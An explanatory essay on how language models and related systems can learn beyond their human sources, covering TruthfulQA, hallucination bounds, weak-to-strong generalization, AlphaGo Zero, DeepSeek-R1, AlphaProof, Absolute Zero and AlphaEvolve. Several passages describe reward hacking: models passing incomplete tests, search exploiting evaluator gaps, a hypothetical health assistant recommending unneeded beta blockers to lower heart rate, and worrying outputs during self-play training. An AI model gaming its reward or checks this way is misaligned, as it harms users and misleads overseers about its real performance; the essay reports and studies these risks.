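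Other experiments used mathematical functions and biased coins. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often write down the function that connected them, such as x + 14, and calculate its inverse, although it struggled with more complicated functions. In the coin experiment, the models had to distinguish a 70 per cent chance of heads from an 80 per cent chance, which takes at least 122 flips for 90 per cent confidence. Few of the trained models reliably stated the right figure, but the researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the models assigned for 22 of 24 trained versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 of GPT-4.

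Putting up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt worked much worse than training on them, so the model had probably inferred the hidden facts during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But performance was unreliable, and the training data consisted entirely of examples about the hidden facts, while in ordinary text such evidence is rare and mixed with irrelevant material. The hidden facts were also things the models could already describe. A model that recognises Paris from distances is matching evidence to a place it has read about, whereas Kepler had to find a description of planetary motion that nobody had yet applied to the data.

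Studies before and after *Connecting the Dots* found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a later one, in which models could describe a behaviour they had learned only from examples. In two earlier ones, some sources in the training data agreed with other training examples and some contradicted them, and models absorbed more information from the sources that agreed. This suggests that training does not always weight every source equally, so a reliable minority could have more influence than it would in a simple vote. The effect depends on the training data containing something to check the sources against.

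### Better than each author, but not yet new to all

Cunningham distinguishes four standards for calling a model superhuman. The weakest requires the model's average error to be no larger than a typical person's. A higher standard compares the model with the average of everyone's answers, and another with the best single person. The most demanding compares it, on every question, with whoever answered that question best.

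The chess models beat the best single player in their training data, but they didn't need new moves to do so. If the voting explanation is right, they mostly chose moves that many weak players would also have chosen, but avoided blunders more consistently. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

The experiments with combined facts and hidden cities come closer to the most demanding standard, because the conclusions were not stated anywhere in the training data. However, the researchers created these gaps in the data by inventing or renaming things, and they knew all the answers. Cunningham had not found a clear example of a real question that a language model could answer reliably and no person could. He also noted that many tests would miss such a case, because they treat human answers as correct by definition.

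He describes how a model might still contain an undiscovered pattern, as in the example of Brahe's journal. If astronomers have missed a cycle in the movements of Venus, the model may repeat their mistake when a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, but follow the real cycle when the prompt is the start of an observation record for that date. People could collect many such predictions and look for the pattern, but they would need new observations to find out whether it was real.

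## What does a model learn from text that is wrong?

Pretraining treats random and systematic errors alike. Sampling at a low temperature can remove random errors, because they are scattered over many wrong answers. But it makes systematic errors more frequent, such as the old claim that humans have 48 chromosomes.

Suppose 70 per cent of the texts that discuss whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon repeat the myth that it is, and 30 per cent deny it. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the texts that date a certain bridge give the right year, while the other 70 per cent are split evenly among ten wrong years. A model that predicts these texts faithfully learns exactly these shares. At temperature 1, it repeats the myth 70 per cent of the time and misdates the bridge equally often. Lower temperatures have opposite effects on the two questions:

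| Temperature | Right about the Wall | Right about the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% |

More text of the same kind only makes the model's estimate of the 70 per cent more precise. A prompt that resembles an astronomy paper may help, unless astronomers make the same mistake.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false statement that a model makes because people often write it. The benchmark has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, while people answered 94 per cent truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most other language tasks.

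*TruthfulQA* considers two explanations for why larger models repeat more myths. They may learn the training distribution better, as in the Great Wall example, or the questions may exploit weaknesses of larger models that have nothing to do with imitation. Lin and colleagues point out that they would expect this result if models learn false answers from their training text. They suggest that training with objectives other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than building larger models would.

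Developers have since added such training, and the pattern has changed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which later stages of training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which the test's creators published in January 2025, reports that the most capable models now often scored highest. The strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, was probably close to the human level, so the test has little room to distinguish between the models of 2026.

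High scores on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators responded with a version that pairs each correct answer with one imitative falsehood, of similar format and length where possible. Some clues to the correct answer remain. *Judging by the cover*, an undated analysis of the test, reports that 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation such as "No", against 6 per cent of false ones. Picking the answer that opens with a negation when only one of the pair does, and guessing at random otherwise, would give the correct answer 59.5 per cent of the time.

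True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged, so a model trained to be cautious may choose them for reasons unrelated to their truth. The questions have been public since 2021, and later models may have been trained on the answers. A good score is therefore consistent with a model having overcome popular myths, but doesn't establish it.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

A base model would still make false statements even if every falsehood were removed from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this for hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

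The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It divides a set of plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The judge's task is to classify a mixture in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge if it accepts exactly those statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

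err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the mixture that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. The model's rate of false statements is at least twice its rate of misjudgments, minus two corrections that are often small.

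The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both lead to false statements. If it accepts an error, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid statements, some share of the training text lies below the threshold, and the share of the model's output below the threshold must be the same to within δ. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

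A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5 per cent. If the model misclassifies 10 per cent of the mixture and δ is 1 per cent, at least 18 per cent of its statements are false. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling would reduce the loss.

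The judge does worst on arbitrary facts that the corpus doesn't contain, since no pattern can reveal them. To estimate how common these are, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the probability that the next one will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should give false birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time. The exact bound is somewhat lower, because it subtracts a fixed amount (about half a percentage point for birthdays), a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and δ. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 18 per cent minus δ.

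Hallucinations arise when few texts state a fact, whereas imitative falsehoods arise when many texts repeat an error. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts state it, and they learn popular myths for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to raise error rates above their bound, but they don't analyse that case formally.

A model can also make errors because it sees too little context. A model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If half of such sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much correct text it trains on.

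The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it doesn't reproduce the distribution of text. Developers could train models to behave more like this program after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score.

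"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1. A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain, which scores 0. This scoring discourages guessing, but it doesn't discourage a model from repeating a myth in which it has high confidence.

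### Producing valid statements from examples alone

The results so far concern models that match the probabilities of their training text. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask whether a learner could produce new valid statements without relying on probabilities. They describe a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list the learner can consult, then reveals its strings one by one in any order, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the learner must write one it has not yet seen. Nobody tells the learner whether it is right. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it writes belongs to the secret language.

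Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages, meaning any list, even an infinite one, that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that naming the secret language is impossible in general, even for simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later showed how few families allow it. For example, suppose one candidate language contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. After seeing a thousand even-length strings, the learner still can't know which candidate is right, but any even-length string it writes is valid in both.

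Choosing the first language on the list that fits all the examples can fail. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that if a larger language containing the secret one comes earlier on the list, no example will ever rule out the larger one. The successful algorithm, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarises, instead builds a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the ones before it. It writes from the last language in the chain among those it has considered so far. Eventually the secret language joins the chain, and every later language in the chain is contained in it, so the output is valid.

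So the learner can go beyond its examples without feedback, but the range of what it generates may become very narrow. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that a program that wrote only "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. The theorem also assumes that the secret language is on the list, and it sets no general limit on how long the learner may take.

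Mehrotra and colleagues then let the opponent include unmarked wrong examples. They prove that success remains possible for every countable list if and only if the share of wrong examples shrinks towards zero. The total number of wrong examples may still be infinite.

A constant share of wrong examples can make the task impossible. Suppose there are eleven candidate languages, each containing all whole numbers except those that leave a particular remainder when divided by 11. If the opponent lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, about 9 per cent of the examples are wrong whichever candidate is the secret one. However many examples the learner sees, all eleven candidates fit them equally well, and any number it writes is invalid in one of them. Mehrotra and colleagues show that the learner can always succeed if at most 10 per cent of the examples are wrong and there are no more than ten candidates.

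Human writing is probably closer to the case where the share of wrong examples stays constant, because there is no reason to expect the proportion of false statements to fall to zero as a corpus grows. However, the theorem assumes the worst possible opponent, and real text contains regularities that a learner can use. Mehrotra and colleagues found that covering a substantial part of the language is harder than covering a small part, and can fail even when the share of wrong examples shrinks to zero. It becomes possible again if the opponent can't present difficult examples too early, which loosely resembles training models on easier material first.

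*Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) studies how wrong examples affect a learner that must succeed by a deadline that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For some collections of languages, a single wrong example makes this impossible, but any collection that can tolerate one wrong example can tolerate any fixed number. If the deadline may vary with the secret language and the number of wrong examples, a wrong example can make success impossible only for uncountable collections, so a learner with a countable list of languages avoids the problem.

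*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) counts the learner's mistakes instead of asking when the last one occurs. Its algorithm gives each candidate a weight and writes the string backed by the most total weight. A candidate gains weight when it allows the opponent's next example but not the learner's string. With N candidates and M wrong examples, the learner makes at most 2 × (M + log₂ N) mistakes. For 1,024 candidates and five wrong examples, the limit is 30 mistakes.

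If the wrong examples never stop, this algorithm guarantees only that the learner's long-run rate of mistakes is no higher than the opponent's. A learner with that guarantee might do no better than its sources. For it to do better, the wrong examples would have to become rare, or the learner would need more information about which examples are wrong.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

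Pretraining can supply some of that further information. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn a task from a weaker one that often gets it wrong. They first trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples. Next they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset). For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

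gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained on the supervisor's faulty labels, and the ceiling is the strong model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 40 per cent.

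The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Method that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
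| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict text from similar conversations |

In the language tasks, the confidence method added a term to the loss that favoured the student's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, but with small students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. None of the methods worked on every kind of task.

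Burns and colleagues suggest that the student succeeds because pretraining has already given it most of the ability, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. For instance, a model that can write complicated code may already represent whether code follows an instruction, so even unreliable labels can draw that out. This would explain how a student can outperform its supervisor without learning anything that people don't already know.

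The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed on some wrong answers. Copying increased during training, and students started to fit the supervisor's errors before they had seen every example once. The researchers used the correct answers to find the best point to stop training, and stopping there improved the results considerably. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorise arbitrary labels.

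The researchers intended the weak model to stand for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. One of the two weaknesses they describe in this analogy is that the student may have seen similar tasks, with correct answers, in its pretraining text. Abilities beyond human knowledge would not appear there and might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this partly by using AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label pictures for a model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student still recovered about 40 to 60 per cent of the gap.

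The other weakness is that the supervisors' errors were relatively unfamiliar to the students, because pretraining had not taught them to imitate small language models. A model trained on human text has already learned to predict human errors. Burns and colleagues warn that a superhuman model might simply reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, and that their experiments may therefore overstate how well the method would work with human supervisors. The risk is probably greatest for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, which a model could learn first from its training text and then again from its supervisors.

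## What can replace human answers as a training signal?

Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A model could therefore learn to factor numbers from a program that only multiplies. In this kind of training, the score depends on whether an answer passes a test, not on whether a person has given it before, so a model can learn something that no person has shown it. How much it learns depends on what the test checks and how often the model's answers pass.

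### Learning Go without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

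Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, presented its successor, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, by repeating three steps:

1. **Search.** A network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 to 1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which explore different continuations of the game.
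2. **Play.** The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
3. **Update.** Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the shares of simulations that tried each move, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

At each point in a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

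Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with a probability of 60 per cent, 80 simulations and an average evaluation of 0.10 gets 0.17. A move with a probability of 5 per cent, 2 simulations and an average evaluation of 0.05 gets 0.22, so the next simulation tries it. In this way the search gives unlikely moves a chance, and it returns to them often only if they lead to good positions.

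The update uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, plus a term for the error in predicting the winner. When a network learns from human games, the target is 100 per cent for the move the person played. In AlphaGo Zero, the target for each move is the share of search simulations that tried it. If the network gives a move a probability of 5 per cent but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations try it, training pushes that probability towards 75 per cent. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns by imitation, but it imitates its own network combined with search, which plays better than the network alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

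The first version trained for three days on 4.9 million games and then beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it against earlier programs on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games:

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
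| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. In positions from professional games, it picked the human's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network of the same size and 51.3 per cent for the larger one. Yet the self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training, so matching professionals' moves more often did not mean playing better. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually favoured previously unknown variations.

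These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human examples, but not that human examples do harm. AlphaGo Master, which lost to AlphaGo Zero 89 games to 11, used the same learning algorithm but trained on human games and also relied on board features people had designed, so the human games were not the only difference between the two programs.

The rules of Go determine the winner with certainty, and a computer can easily play millions of games. But the result of a game doesn't show which moves won it, and a program's wins against itself are weaker evidence of how it would do against a very different opponent. AlphaGo Zero also needed the complete rules to simulate games, and few problems outside games have them.

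### Scoring a language model's answers

Developers of language models can get a similar signal from questions whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model R1-Zero this way, without first fine-tuning the base model on worked solutions. For mathematics problems, the model had to write its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with a reference answer. For programming problems, the checker ran the model's code on test cases. The model also earned points for marking where its reasoning began and ended, but DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself.

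DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares several answers to the same question. In each step, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward r. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. A correct answer has a larger effect on the model when correct answers are rarer, since its advantage is +2.65 if only one of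 the eight is correct but +0.38 if seven are.

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, which makes such groups less common but doesn't prevent them. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts still has an 85 per cent chance of failing all 16 (0.99^16 = 0.85).

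Two safeguards keep the model from changing too quickly. One limits how much an update can raise the training objective by changing an answer's probability. The other is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. During training, the model's answers became longer and it increasingly rechecked its reasoning and tried alternatives, although the training did not directly reward this.

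DeepSeek also trained a version on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style, to make its answers easier to read. That version scored 59.0 per cent on the same examination, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0 per cent. This suggests that the model learned something from the scores that it had not learned from the examples, but DeepSeek attributes the low starting point partly to the small number of examples. R1-Zero also drew on human demonstrations, because its base model had learned from a large amount of mathematical text and code, and from web pages that included many answers by OpenAI's models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this earlier training enabled the model to produce plausible answers for the checker to choose between.

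A matching final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because a model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. A reference answer can also be wrong. Training with an answer key from 1955 would have made a model less likely to give the correct number of human chromosomes. Test cases can also miss errors. If the task is to write a program that recognises prime numbers and the tests are 2, 9 and 11, a program will pass if it calls every number except 9 prime.

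Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. DeepSeek did not use a second model to judge reasoning tasks because it had found such judges vulnerable to reward hacking during long training. For general conversation, it used a judge trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it could lead to reward hacking.

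DeepSeek predicts that this approach could solve "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however hard the task is for people. But even with a good verifier, training has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a correct answer.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A reference answer exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. A proof assistant can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before. In Lean, a very short theorem with its proof looks like this:

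`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that adding two natural numbers in either order gives the same result. The part after it is the proof, which applies a theorem from Lean's library to a and b. A small program called the kernel works out what the proof establishes and accepts it only if that matches the statement. If the proof used `Nat.mul_comm` instead, it would establish a × b = b × a, and the kernel would reject it. A long proof may have thousands of steps, and the kernel checks each one the same way.

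AlphaProof uses Lean's proof check as a reward. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) had applied AlphaZero to board games. For AlphaProof, a separate model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and training made the steps of every verified proof more probable. A mistranslated problem could still be useful practice, because Lean can check a proof of the formal statement even if it differs from the original problem.

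AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, another system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point below the gold medal threshold. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

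AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It wrote variations of the competition problems, proved those it could, and learned from the proofs until it found a full solution. This is one way to handle empty groups, since an easier variation can provide a reward when the original problem provides none.

If the kernel works correctly, an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a translator accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it. Lean also defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, which can change the meaning of a formula that looks correct. Finally, Lean doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting, so a system rewarded for any new proof could keep proving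 trivial facts about large numbers.

### A model that writes its own problems

AlphaProof learned mainly from problems people had written. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed this source as well by training a single language model both to write programming problems and to solve them, using Python to check its work.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, a program might double every number in a list and then drop the first one. Given the input [3, 5, 8], it returns [10, 16]. The model may have to predict this output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the program in Python gives the correct output. When the model has to find an input, [0, 5, 8] is as good as [3, 5, 8], because both produce [10, 16].

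To keep the problems at a useful level, Zhao and colleagues had the model attempt each new problem several times and calculated the share s of correct attempts. The reward for writing the problem is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the model attempts each problem eight times, the reward is 0.75 for a problem it solves twice and 0.125 for one it solves seven times. There is no reward for a problem it always or never solves. The highest reward, 0.875, is for a problem it solves only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

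Training on these programming problems also improved the models' mathematics. One model with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 points in its average mathematics score, and a similar model specialised in code gained 15.2. Code models that other researchers had trained with checkable rewards gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Across coding and mathematics, Zhao and colleagues' system scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier models that had learned from human-written problems without worked solutions. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights to 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

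The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the gains depended partly on what they had learned. For example, the specialised code model started 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

Running a program shows what it returns for a given input, but not whether the problem is worth solving, so the model can earn points for writing a program that is merely tedious to follow. The reward also doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B occasionally wrote worrying passages while working on problems, and they call for research on the safety of this kind of training.

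### Searching with a scoring program

Many problems have no single correct answer, but a program can still score two answers to determine which is better. Google DeepMind has used such scores in FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, and in AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025. Both systems use a language model to search for better programs and use the scores to choose which programs to keep, without changing the model's weights.

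*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a system that maintains a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The process then repeats with the improved population. Because the language model keeps starting from programs that already score well, a series of small changes can lead to a program that the model would be very unlikely to write in a single attempt.

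Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a 10 × 10 grid so that no three lie on a straight line. The first program might go through the grid in order and add every point that doesn't complete a line. The evaluator runs the program and scores it by the number of points placed, or zero if any three lie on a line. No one needs to know the best arrangement to calculate this score. The language model might then change the program to start from the edges, and if the new version places more points, it becomes a basis for further changes.

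Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely any efficient method can approximate the best solution to certain problems. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, one of these problems is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists more practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and designing hardware circuits.

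An exact evaluator can confirm that an arrangement obeys the rules and compute its score, but it can't show that no better arrangement exists. It also has to check every rule that matters. If the evaluator in the example checked only rows, columns and diagonals, it would accept the points (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5), which lie on a steeper line. A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find such a gap, because breaking a rule the evaluator doesn't check makes a higher score possible.

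*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent much of their work on writing a good evaluator. They took many months to discover hidden constraints and adjust the evaluator's scores to guide the system towards valid solutions. They noticed many requirements only when early results violated them. Human knowledge therefore still enters the process, but as a description of what counts as a solution.

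### Rewards from measured consequences

The checkers described so far run on a computer, so they only work on problems that people can state formally. Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from measured events in the world instead. Their essay distinguishes judging an action in advance from measuring its consequences. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is measuring a consequence. Both scores come from people, but only the taster's can reward a recipe that experts would have dismissed.

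Their other examples include exam results for a system that teaches a language, carbon dioxide measurements for one that works on global warming, and tensile strength for one that designs materials. A separate neural network would choose and combine such measurements according to each user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would gradually adjust this combination based on the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton sketch this design but don't test it.

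Measuring consequences can reveal that a widely accepted belief is false, but only if the measurement is good enough. A system rewarded for matching the human chromosome counts published before 1956 would have learned the wrong number. Measurements also don't directly show what caused a result. If a user sleeps better after following a system's advice, the cause may be the advice, a holiday or chance.

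Reward hacking also remains possible. A health assistant rewarded for lowering resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to people who don't need them. Silver and Sutton expect that signs of human concern or dissatisfaction could often correct a bad reward before it did serious harm, but they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed. The correction depends on users noticing the problem. If someone is pleased with bad advice, their satisfaction reinforces it, so training again relies on the flawed human judgement that measured rewards were supposed to avoid.

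Experiments in the world are also much slower than games of Go, and Silver and Sutton suggest that this delay may naturally limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. A simulator can provide scores faster, as in their example of designing materials, but a system that learns from one may find materials that are strong only in the simulation.

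## Can a model improve by judging its own answers?

The training signals in the previous section all came from outside the model, such as the rules of Go, a proof assistant or a measurement. Many questions have no such checker, so researchers have also had models score their own answers and then trained them on those scores. This has often improved their test results, which is puzzling because the process seems to add no information beyond what the model already contained.

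### Where the improvement could come from

The objection to self-training has a precise form in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text a model learned from, and Y anything computed from X, such as the model's own answers. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If nothing in the corpus gives a clue to someone's birthday, a model can't work it out by guessing dates, grading its guesses and training on the ones it graded highest.

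However, this way of measuring information ignores the computation needed to extract it. By this measure, the factors of 8,633 add no information for someone who has the number, but they are still useful to anyone who hasn't factored it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless until someone decrypts them. Similarly, a mathematician learns something by proving a theorem, even though the axioms already implied the theorem.

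In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured what models can learn from data produced by a simple rule. They used cellular automata, rows of cells containing 0 or 1 in which every cell changes at each step according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The rule and the starting row fix the result, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could predict it with certainty. The models quickly learned a rule that produces repeating patterns, but made no progress on one whose results look random. On a third rule, which produces complicated but partly regular patterns, they kept improving as they used more computation. Finzi and colleagues also point to AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm and ended up with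 megabytes of learned strategy.

Self-training can help when the training data imply better answers than the model usually gives, but it can't supply a missing observation. Before 1956, a model could in principle have used Painter's remark to question the figure of 48 chromosomes, but it couldn't have produced Tjio and Levan's new count.

### The gap between generating and verifying

To benefit from its own judgements, a model has to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form,

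gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then judges its answers, accepting 32 of the 40 right ones and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 56 accepted answers, 57 per cent are right, compared with 40 per cent of all 100, so the gap is 17 points. If the model had accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 40 per cent of the accepted answers would be right, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would bring no improvement.

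Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families and had each model judge its own answers. In mathematics, when medium and large models explained their judgements, the answers they favoured were more accurate on average than their full set of answers. With almost every method of judging, the answers favoured by the smallest models were no more accurate than their full set, or were less accurate.

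The researchers also tried sudoku puzzles on a 4 × 4 grid, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, was right in 9 per cent of its attempts and in 26 per cent of the attempts it judged correct. The version with 7 billion weights was right 2 per cent of the time and gained nothing from judging its answers, because it couldn't carry out even this easy check.

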